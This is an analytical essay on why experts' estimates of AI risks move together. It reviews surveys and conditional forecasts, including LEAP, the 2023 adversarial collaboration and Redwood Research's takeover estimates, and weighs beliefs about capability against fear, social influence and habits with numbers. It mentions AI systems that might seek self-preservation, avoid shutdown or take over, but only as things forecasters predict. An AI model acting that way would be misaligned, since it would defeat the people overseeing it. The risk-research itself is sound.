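Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind experts' attitudes by asking people with experience in machine learning or AI safety to rate their agreement with nine statements. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters, which Field calls the "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspectives. People in the first cluster tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the second expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

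The statement closest to a belief about capability was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field reports that 42% of respondents agreed with the statement and that agreement was highly correlated with other beliefs. The capability argument predicts this correlation, but the wording produces some of it, because the statement includes a judgement about worry and is therefore bound to correlate with other statements about worry. Someone who expects AGI in ten years and isn't worried about it may agree with the spirit of the statement without believing that AGI is far away.

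Field's diagram of the most strongly connected beliefs contains five statements. They concern whether AI systems will have their own goals, whether people can turn them off, whether they will try to preserve themselves, and how seriously to take catastrophic risk. None of them is about how far away AGI is or whether existing methods can produce it. The diagram does include a measure of "timelines", but this records when respondents think people should build AGI, not when they expect it. Disagreement about control therefore seems to be the core of the two clusters.

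The survey is also weak evidence about bundling across the three kinds of risk. It had no separate questions about misuse or structural risk, and people with strong views on AI safety may have been more likely to reply. In the comments, some respondents separated the risks. One considered unethical corporations a more pressing danger than an evil AI, and another thought people paid too much attention to rogue systems and too little to gradual harm to society.

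### High averages without bundling

A group of experts can rate every AI risk high on average even if no single expert rates them all high. Suppose half of the group puts misuse at 20% and misalignment at 2%, while the other half puts misuse at 2% and misalignment at 20%. The group's average is 11% for both risks, although each expert rates one high and the other low.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of experts. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks in three rounds, seeing one another's answers and reasons between rounds. They estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and still above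 5% for all 24 with practical safeguards in place.

However, the experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. A specialist in cyberattacks may have contributed to one average and an economist to another, so the high averages could come from 24 groups that each worry about their own subject. All the experts saw the full list only when they chose their three greatest concerns. Nora's and Victor's choices would show how they rank the risks, but not that her estimates are twenty times his.

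Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, which allows a limited test of whether ratings move together among experts who rated more than one risk. But those risks will usually be closely related, since they fall within one person's expertise, and related risks overlap. For instance, the study's "dangerous capabilities" category includes weapons development, which also fits its category of weapons and cyberattacks. The discussion between rounds might also have reduced the differences between experts that a correlation depends on.

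### The same risk with slow and rapid progress

None of these surveys shows how much a person's estimates would change if they changed their mind about capability. Conditional forecasts come closer. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, includes some from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

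| Outcome | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 1.4 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

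Every estimate rises with faster progress, as it should if the capability argument is right, but the amounts differ greatly. This is partly because much of the expected growth in cybercrime doesn't depend on rapid progress. Losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expects them to more than double by 2031 even if progress is slow. That increase is about half the one expected if progress is rapid. The comparison is rough, because one outcome is a probability and the other a sum of money, and many of the reported crimes may involve no AI.

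The panel also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the median expert expects the number to stay about the same. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Forecasters who expected higher numbers argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. A ruler who deliberately uses AI in this way is misusing it, though competition between parties or states might also push democracies in that direction. The institute gives no figure for slow progress, so these forecasts show the direction of the effect but not its size.

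Nobody on the panel estimated the three kinds of risk separately. The forecasts of catastrophe cover misuse, misalignment and anything else AI might directly cause. They are still consistent with the expectation that capability changes the most extreme risks by the largest factor, and harms that existing systems already cause by a smaller factor.

The medians may hide large differences between individuals. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 5% if progress is slow, and at 10%, 2% and 20%, in the same order, if progress is rapid. The median rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%, but the first forecaster's estimate rises tenfold, the second's doesn't change, and the third's rises fourfold.

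The order of the groups, from highest estimate to lowest, also changes from one risk to the next. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a far lower chance of extinction from AI than experts did. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. The median member of the public gave 35%, even though voters in the 2023 survey had rated AI risks as more likely than experts did. The people and dates differ, so these figures don't measure bundling directly, but they show that scepticism about the worst outcomes can go with high estimates for smaller ones.

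### Two camps that one curve cannot join

People who share one risk curve can't give estimates outside its range, so a pair of camps with very different estimates provides a test.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the causes of their disagreement. Rosenberg (2025) explores the limits of this approach in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks they read, forecast and debated. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

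Sceptics and concerned participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that left the world economy or population at a tiny fraction of its present size for at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant began at 25% and ended at 20%. Their final estimates still differed by a factor of about 167.

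LEAP's median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If everyone accepted those forecasts, no belief about the pace of progress could produce the sceptics' 0.12% or the concerned camp's 20%. Even if the sceptics were certain of slow progress and the concerned camp certain of rapid progress, their estimates would differ only fivefold. The actual estimates differ about 167-fold, which leaves a factor of about 33 unexplained.

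The two projects forecast different outcomes, but this explains only the sceptics' side of the mismatch. An existential catastrophe is much more extreme than the death of 10% of humanity, so a sceptic could accept a 2% chance of the lesser disaster and still arrive at 0.12% by thinking that only about one in 17 such disasters would be existential. The concerned camp's 20% is harder to reconcile, since nearly any existential catastrophe by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe in LEAP's sense. Members of that camp must think advanced AI is more dangerous than LEAP's median expert does, or expect AI to become much more powerful than the rapid scenario describes.

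The institute also chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so their estimates differ more than those of ordinary forecasters. The 2022 tournament is a fairer comparison and used the same outcome as LEAP. Its median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and its median expert gave 12%. These figures nearly fit the range from 2% to 10%. But if capability alone explained them, the superforecasters would have to be almost certain of slow progress, and even certainty of rapid progress would bring the experts only to 10%.

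LEAP's scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030, a serious limit when the risk runs to 2100. A person who expects slow progress until 2030 may still expect superhuman systems by 2045. The slow scenario therefore includes many futures in which AI eventually becomes very capable, which brings the long-term estimates for slow and rapid progress closer together than if capability stayed low. Consistent with this, the table shows that rapid progress multiplies the chance of catastrophe by 12.5 for the period to 2030, but only by five for the longer periods. A curve based on capability in 2060 would probably be steeper and could explain more of the gap.

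### What counts as slow progress

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also criticises the scenarios used in the panel's first wave. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write literature reviews like a capable doctoral student, and load a dishwasher in some homes. The essay argues that this is a lot of progress and that the lowest scenario should have described stagnation. By labelling it "slow", the institute might also have influenced what forecasters considered normal.

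One of the institute's researchers replied that panellists had to choose the scenario that best matched their view, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. The criticism is now much weaker for programming, because AI agents often complete tasks that would take a person a day. But the slow scenario is still vague because it sets only an upper limit on progress, so one expert may have imagined stagnation and another everything in the description.

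If the slow scenario assumes too much progress, LEAP's curve leaves out the lowest levels of capability. The chance of catastrophe if AI stopped improving now could be well below 2%. A shared curve could then include estimates closer to the sceptics', but it would still not reach 20%.

The same essay criticised the institute for treating shares of the panel as probabilities. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the institute reported those shares as the scenarios' probabilities. A forecaster who is 90% sure that a candidate will win 55% of the vote shouldn't report a 55% chance of victory. The institute later changed its wording. This problem affects measurements of what people believe about capability more than it affects the conditional forecasts, which start from a given scenario.

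### What the two camps disagreed about

In the 2023 collaboration, the two camps disagreed about how long it would take AI to become far more capable than people in all relevant areas. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Only the first of these disagreements is about capability, although the difficulty of killing everyone depends partly on how capable the attacker is.

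Participants also searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might reduce the disagreement between the camps. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could operate autonomously and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. But a test result from before 2030 is weak evidence about the systems of 2080, and the institute also allowed for the chance that the result would be what both camps expected, so the 5% is not the share of the disagreement that capability explains.

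Most of the disagreement disappeared when the camps considered the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low human well-being. The median sceptic then gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. One explanation is that both camps expect very capable AI eventually and disagree mainly about when it will come, which would mean that beliefs about capability explain much of their disagreement about risk. But the wider set of outcomes could also have narrowed the gap, since a sceptic who thinks extinction nearly impossible may think widespread misery quite likely. The study changed the time horizon and the outcomes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

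### Pace of progress or effects of progress

Economics offers the clearest attempt to separate beliefs about AI capability from beliefs about its consequences. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts, including a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and an estimate by three economists that it would add 2.8 points. Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On that view, forecasters differ mainly because some expect much more capable systems.

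Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this with a survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and reached the opposite conclusion. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast several features of the American economy. Participants gave overall forecasts, then forecasts for three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and estimated the probability of each scenario.

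Two economists can disagree about growth because they disagree about AI progress or about the economy. Suppose both expect 2% growth if AI progress is slow and 4% if it is rapid, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3%, and the difference comes entirely from their beliefs about AI. If both instead give rapid progress a 10% chance, but one expects an extra percentage point of growth in every scenario, the difference comes entirely from their beliefs about the economy.

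Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts and combined the distributions. They then divided the total variance into four parts. Two parts reflect each forecaster's own uncertainty, about which scenario will happen and about what will follow from it. The other two reflect disagreement between forecasters, on the same two questions. For economists' forecasts, those two parts were as follows:

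| Outcome | Disagreement about effects, as a share of total variance | Disagreement about pace, as a share of total variance | Pace as a share of all disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2030 | 16.1% | 0.3% | about 2% |
| Growth, 2050 | 19.4% | 0.3% | about 2% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work, 2030 | 11.6% | 0.2% | about 2% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 39.7% | 0.2% | under 1% |
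| Wealth inequality, 2030 | 13.8% | 0.5% | about 3% |
| Wealth inequality, 2050 | 19.0% | 0.1% | under 1% |

Nearly all the disagreement was therefore about what capable AI would do to the economy. Most of the total variance, about 84% for growth in 2030, came from the economists' own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them.

The raw forecasts show why the pace of progress mattered so little. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.0% with slow progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. At those medians, raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20%, and lowering the chance of slow progress by the same amount, would raise expected growth by only 0.17 percentage points. The economists differed by much more about growth within the rapid scenario, where the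 middle half of their forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

But the method probably understates the role of capability. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios in this analysis, so two economists who disagreed about which was more likely counted as agreeing about the pace of AI. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. Since the median growth forecasts were 2.0% for the slow scenario and 2.6% for the moderate one, this range of beliefs could change expected growth by 0.26 percentage points, more than the disagreement about rapid progress could. Even so, the middle half of overall growth forecasts covered one percentage point.

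Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people given the same scenario may also have imagined different AI systems, because each scenario combines research, programming, robotics and other abilities. Some apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI. They think this effect was small, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks than in robotics. They also excluded 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question, because those forecasts were inconsistent with one another under their method.

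Both conclusions may be correct, but for different groups. Karger and colleagues accept that their participants and scenarios might not include the most extreme expectations in the AI industry. Economists who all expect AI's capabilities to stay within a fairly narrow range will disagree mostly about its effects. If one of them argues with someone who expects superhuman AI to redesign the whole economy within a few years, their different expectations about capability could explain much more of the disagreement. Nora and Victor's disagreement could be of either kind.

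The outcomes here are also economic, and expected growth changed much less between scenarios than the chance of catastrophe did. Beliefs about capability could therefore explain more of the disagreement about AI risk, but they don't necessarily do so. In LEAP, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. An economist who gave rapid progress a 6.7% chance and slow progress the rest would estimate about 2.5% overall, and one who gave rapid progress 20% would estimate 3.6%. Real estimates often differ by far more than that 1.1-point gap.

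### Capability's share of the bundling

Together, these results give a rough estimate of what share of the bundling would disappear if everyone agreed about capability. That share is the product of the two risk estimates' correlations with capability belief, divided by the observed correlation between the two estimates.

At the low end, beliefs about capability might explain only 2% of the variation in each risk estimate, as they did for economists' growth forecasts. Each risk estimate would then correlate with those beliefs at about 0.14, so the beliefs would produce a correlation of 0.02 between any two risk estimates. If the observed correlation is about 0.5, close to the average among the public's eight concerns, beliefs about capability would explain about 4% of it.

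The steepest curve discussed so far gives a high estimate of how much capability explains. It comes from Redwood Research, whose rough guesses for the danger of an AI takeover run from 0.25% at their lowest level of capability to 25% at their highest. If the concerned camp gave the highest level an 80% chance and the sceptics gave it 10%, with the lowest level as the only alternative, their estimates would be 20% and 2.7%. The first matches the concerned camp's real figure, but the second is more than twenty times the sceptics' 0.12%. To reach 0.12% on a curve that ends at 25%, a person would have to give the highest level less than a one in 200 chance, even if they thought the lower levels carried no risk.

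In this example, beliefs about capability produce about a sevenfold gap, while the real gap is 167-fold. Measured in doublings, that is 2.9 out of 7.4, or about 40%. If beliefs about capability spread people's estimates of each risk 40% as widely as all causes together, and are unrelated to the other causes, each estimate will correlate with those beliefs at about 0.4. The beliefs would then produce a correlation of about 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) between estimates of two risks. That would be about a third of an observed correlation of 0.5, or about half of an observed correlation of 0.3, which may be closer to the truth for experts' estimates of different kinds of risk.

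A reasonable range for capability's share is therefore 5% to 50%, with about 20% as a single guess. The camps' near agreement over a thousand years suggests the share could be higher, especially if beliefs about the second half of the century matter more than beliefs about 2030. The share will be lower for pairs that include a risk such as cybercrime, whose estimates change little between scenarios. These numbers combine studies of different people and outcomes, so a single good study could easily move the estimate outside the range.

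That study would ask several hundred people to estimate the chance of at least four harms, including one from misuse, one from misalignment and one from structural causes. They would estimate each harm overall and then at several fixed levels of capability, each defined by what AI can do in a stated year near the end of the forecast period. They would also answer several differently worded questions about how likely each level is. Researchers could then correlate the overall estimates across harms and do the same within each level. Any correlation that remained within levels would point to a cause other than beliefs about capability. With 500 participants, a remaining correlation of 0.4 would be accurate to within about 0.08.

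LEAP is close to this design, since the same panel forecast catastrophe, cybercrime and the fate of democracies under a shared scenario of rapid progress. Correlations between individual panellists' answers within that scenario would give a first measure of how much risk estimates still move together when capability is held fixed. A later wave could add separate questions about misuse, misalignment and structural risk, and extend the scenarios beyond 2030.

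## Other reasons why one person's estimates are all high or all low

Even if Nora and Victor agreed about what AI systems will be able to do in every future year, her risk estimates might still all be higher than his. Other beliefs and habits can push every estimate the same way, so estimates of different risks would still be correlated among people who agree about capability. Some are beliefs about the world, which evidence can support or undermine. Others, such as a fearful temperament, are facts about the forecaster and have no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

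### Society's response, fragility and the pace of change

The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 debate disagreed about how well society will respond to danger and how hard it would be to kill everyone, as well as about how fast AI will advance. The first two beliefs affect estimates of every kind of AI risk, even at a fixed level of capability. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, but that belief affects estimates of misalignment risk and hardly changes estimates of misuse risk, so it would make a person's two estimates differ.

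Suppose two people are certain that AI will become very capable. They agree that if nobody reacted to warnings, the chance of catastrophe would be 20% from misuse, 25% from misalignment and 30% from structural causes. The first person thinks governments and companies would prevent a quarter of these catastrophes, which leaves 15%, 19% and 23%. The second thinks they would prevent three quarters, which leaves 5%, 6% and 8%. The first person's estimate is about three times the second's for every risk. They can look at how governments have handled earlier dangers to argue about what share would be prevented.

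According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 was itself a sign of rapid progress, so these three became less worried while AI capability was rising.

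Beliefs about how fragile humanity is can also move many of a person's estimates in the same direction. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts from the 2022 tournament with the institute, reports one argument from participants that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. If that is right, extinction is less likely whether the disaster starts with a terrorist, a misaligned system or a war between states. It matters much less for catastrophes short of extinction, so the estimates of two people who disagree about it should differ more for more extreme outcomes.

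The two camps in the 2023 debate also had different views of history. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents.

The view that the world changes slowly explains why a sceptic's estimates are all low better than the comparison with other species explains why a worried person's are all high. If the world changes slowly, AI will improve more slowly, companies will take longer to adopt it, and everyone will have more time to prepare, so all three risks fall. The comparison with other species is a reason to rate the risk from misaligned systems higher, and perhaps also the risk that people gradually lose influence. But it gives little reason to expect more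 misuse, because a criminal uses AI as a tool, while the comparison treats it as a rival species.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the 38 tournament questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This supports the sceptics' general expectation of slow change, although the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The same forecasters underestimated AI progress, so the assumption of slow change is better supported for governments and economies than for AI systems.

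The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Differences in trust compound across the steps. Someone who gives each step of a five-step argument a 90% chance of being right should give the whole argument 59%, while someone who gives each step 60% should give it only 8%. These arguments matter more for misalignment than for cyberattacks, which people can already observe, so this difference would probably produce less bundling than beliefs about how society responds.

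### Fear, liking and habits with numbers

Some people worry about nearly every risk and others about almost none, as the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (1996) observed in *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*. He measured people's general sensitivity to risk by averaging their ratings of several risks unrelated to radiation. Together with their attitude to nuclear power and their specific fear of radiation, this average helped to predict how dangerous they considered nuclear waste. In *Factors in Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (2000) wrote that these three factors together explain well over 30–40% of the variation, so sensitivity alone must explain less than the three combined.

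If the same trait affects ratings of AI, it will make a person's estimates all high or all low at any level of capability. The trait is a poor reason for a high or low estimate, because neither Nora's nervousness about other dangers nor Victor's calm about them is evidence about AI.

People may also judge a technology by whether they like it. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a feeling that something is good or bad. High-risk activities usually have high benefits too, since people would otherwise ban them, but people tend to judge an activity's benefits as lower when they judge its risks as higher. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people derive both judgements from one overall feeling.

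They tested this by asking 54 psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and chemical plants. About half the students had roughly five seconds for each rating, which left little time to weigh pros and cons. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.12 among students without a time limit and −0.37 among those with one. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.71. In a second experiment, information that made a technology seem better or worse overall changed people's judgements of both its risks and its benefits.

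Benefit ratings can help distinguish this shortcut from reasoning about capability. People who rate the risks high because they expect powerful AI should also expect large benefits, since an AI system that can design a pathogen can probably help design a medicine. People who rate the risks high because they dislike AI should rate the benefits low. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that higher risk ratings for AI went with lower benefit ratings, among both experts and the public. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes this inverse relationship as common across many technologies.

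This counts against capability as the main influence on those ratings, but it doesn't prove that people were following their feelings. Someone who expects misaligned AI to end in disaster has good reason to expect few benefits from it. Others may subtract the benefits when asked about risk, a possibility Finucane and colleagues raise about earlier studies. It would be better to ask survey respondents how large the benefits of AI would be if nothing went badly wrong. If belief in capability explains Nora's worry, she should then expect larger benefits than Victor does.

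A person's habits with numbers can also make their estimates all high or all low. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, members of the public put the chance of human extinction about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that this problem probably affected the tournament's participants less, since they had more practice with probabilities or had already formed views. But even the participants differed in how they used the scale. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that seven of 163 forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and ten of 161 did so for nuclear weapons.

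No evidence could change the mind of a forecaster who literally meant zero, so most of these people had probably just rounded. If one person rounds every small chance down to zero and another never writes less than 1%, they will seem to disagree about every unlikely catastrophe, even if they would describe the dangers in the same words.

The format of survey questions can also make one person's answers more alike. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, discusses a study that found an unusually strong link between trust and perceived risk. The study measured both by asking people whether they agreed or disagreed with similar statements, and he reports that his later research confirmed that this can inflate a correlation. A survey that lists eight worries about AI on one page with identical scales could have the same problem.

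### Following one's group

People can adopt several estimates at once from people they trust or want to please. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* points out that such pressures can raise or lower estimates, since one person may want to look forward to a bright future and another may take pride in being willing to face doom. The essay cites an analysis of many experiments in which people chose to read material supporting their views almost twice as often as material opposing them. If Nora and Victor both read this way, their estimates could diverge on every risk without either noticing.

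In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that four months of discussion in the 2022 tournament changed so few minds partly because people looked for evidence that confirmed their views. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when they could soon have been proved wrong. However, honest disagreement about capability would produce much the same pattern, because two people who expect AI to improve at different rates will agree about next year and disagree widely about 2100.

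The 2023 project produced more direct evidence that groups influence their members' estimates. It looked at questions that might change participants' estimates by 2030, and one that was highly informative for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is more likely to be inference than conformity. If people whose reasoning Victor trusts have become much more worried by 2030, he can infer that something surprising has happened, even before he finds out what it was. The institute has not yet separated this explanation from simple deference. It could do so by, for example, giving participants the new evidence first and then telling them what their peers now think. If peers matter only as a source of information, their views should then make little difference to participants' estimates.

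Bundling is harder to interpret when people defer to others, even if they do so sensibly. If fifty people take all three of their estimates from one careful analyst, the survey will show fifty matching bundles that together contain little more information than the analyst's own estimates.

### Which belief came first

All these influences can also shape what people believe about AI capability. A frightened person may find stories about superhuman AI more believable, and a member of a sceptical group may learn to dismiss them. A researcher who compares people with the same belief about capability will therefore remove some of the effect of fear or group membership, and overestimate the effect of that belief.

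Failing to measure fear can make a researcher greatly overestimate the role of belief about capability. Suppose fear correlates at 0.8 with belief in powerful AI and at 0.7 with estimates of both misuse and misalignment, and nothing else connects the three. The two risk estimates will then correlate at 0.49, and each will correlate with belief about capability at 0.56. A researcher who hadn't measured fear would calculate that this belief accounts for 0.31 (0.56 × 0.56) of the 0.49, or 64% of the correlation between the risk estimates, when it actually accounts for none.

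People can form attitudes to a technology before they have any expertise in it. *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication* (Sjöberg, 1992) describes a study of Swedish school students aged 18 and 19. Those on science and technology courses were much less worried about nuclear technology than the other students, although they had no expert knowledge of it yet. Some nuclear experts may therefore have chosen their profession partly because they weren't afraid of the technology. Conversely, people who already fear an AI catastrophe could enter AI safety because of that fear, and learn there to expect very powerful systems.

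Conditional forecasts partly answer this objection. In the example with fear, people's risk estimates don't depend on capability, so each person should give about the same estimate for slow and rapid progress. If their estimates are much higher for rapid progress, capability does affect their reasoning. But conditional forecasts can't show why a person thinks rapid progress is likely, and a frightened person may give a high estimate in every scenario.

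After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly. They also asked about a world economy that grows by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Hadshar reports the median answers:

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts divided by superforecasters |
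|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, if explosive growth occurs by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, if explosive growth occurs by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed advanced AI, as they should if they think capability affects risk. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the groups shrank by about a fifth when they assumed AGI and by half when they assumed explosive growth.

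Some of the remaining gap may still be about capability. Told to assume AGI "by 2070", one person could imagine it in 2030 and another in 2065, which would leave very different amounts of time for a disaster before 2100. The gap is smaller for 2200, as we would expect if timing were part of the explanation. But the comparison is rough, because fewer than 25 experts answered and the questions with an assumption asked about extinction in general, while the question without one asked only about extinction caused by AI.

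To find out whether beliefs about AI capability affect estimates of risk, researchers need to see what happens to the estimates when those beliefs change. AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 mathematics olympiad would make a good test, because most tournament forecasters had considered it unlikely and it was evidence of capability without being frightening. If beliefs about capability drive estimates of risk, the forecasters most surprised by the result should since have raised all their estimates of AI risk without changing their estimates of asteroid risk.

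### Does the person also fear asteroids?

A control question is about a danger that AI can't affect, such as an asteroid strike. If Nora gives high estimates for misuse, misalignment and structural risk but an ordinary one for an asteroid strike, the reason her AI estimates are all high is probably specific to AI. If her asteroid estimate is also high, the reason is more general.

Sjöberg used the same idea when he compared Swedish nuclear waste experts with the public. The experts rated the risk of nuclear waste far lower than the public did, but rated other risks about the same, including radon in homes, another source of radiation. Their confidence was specific to their own field, so a generally calm temperament couldn't explain it.

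The 2022 tournament gave the opposite result. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that estimates were highly correlated across subjects, with participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tending to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. This is the best evidence that much of the tendency to rate AI risks all high or all low has nothing to do with AI.

However, nuclear war and engineered pandemics are imperfect control questions because powerful AI could make both more likely. AI might help a terrorist design a virus, or it might make a state less confident that its missiles would survive an attack. Natural pandemics are better control questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) gives the tournament's figures for pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The table shows them beside the figures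 for extinction.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert in the subject | Expert divided by superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Pandemic from an engineered pathogen | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Pandemic from any other pathogen | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.2 |

Measured in percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, as the institute says. But the ratio between their extinction estimates was almost as large for nuclear weapons as for AI. Biosecurity experts' estimate for non-engineered pandemics was also more than twice the superforecasters'. Beliefs about AI capability can explain little of the disagreement about nuclear weapons or these pandemics.

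Each row compares superforecasters with a different set of experts, so the ratios may partly reflect worried people choosing to specialise in what worries them. Many of the experts were also socially connected through the effective altruism movement, which treats human extinction as a priority. About 42% of them had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The correlations across subjects don't have this weakness, because they compare the same person's answers to different questions.

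Researchers could use answers about asteroids to estimate how much bundling comes from a general tendency to give high or low estimates. If estimates of misuse and misalignment correlated at 0.5, and each correlated at 0.5 with estimates for asteroids, the general tendency would account for a correlation of 0.25, or half of the bundling. As with capability, one question would measure the tendency badly, so a survey should ask about several unrelated dangers.

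A high estimate for asteroids doesn't prove that fear raised it, because Nora may have good reasons to think civilisation is fragile. To tell the two apart, she could first estimate the chance that an asteroid of a stated size will hit the Earth this century, which depends only on astronomy, and then the chance that civilisation would collapse if it did. Fear, or a habit of writing high numbers, should raise both estimates, while a belief in fragility should raise only the second.

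Some general beliefs are harder to classify as either a cause or a summary of a person's risk estimates. The University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a study of people who think the end of the world is near. Those who thought humans were causing it saw greater danger from economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological threats. A person could reach that belief by studying each threat separately, or adopt it first and let it influence their estimates.

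The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's questions with known answers was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks. This is evidence against general carelessness with probabilities as the cause of high estimates, since the most worried forecasters should then have done badly on those questions. But the 38 questions were about the near future, so they can't rule out a bias that affects only remote catastrophes, where nobody gets corrected.

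The tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and those who were best at this did give lower estimates for every source of catastrophe. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. A high score may therefore partly reflect how well people know their own group rather than better judgment.

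### People who break the pattern

Beliefs about capability don't fully determine estimates of risk. The sceptics in the 2023 debate came close to expecting very powerful AI but little danger from it. Their median forecast gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, compared with 88% for the concerned participants. Yet the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at only 0.12%.

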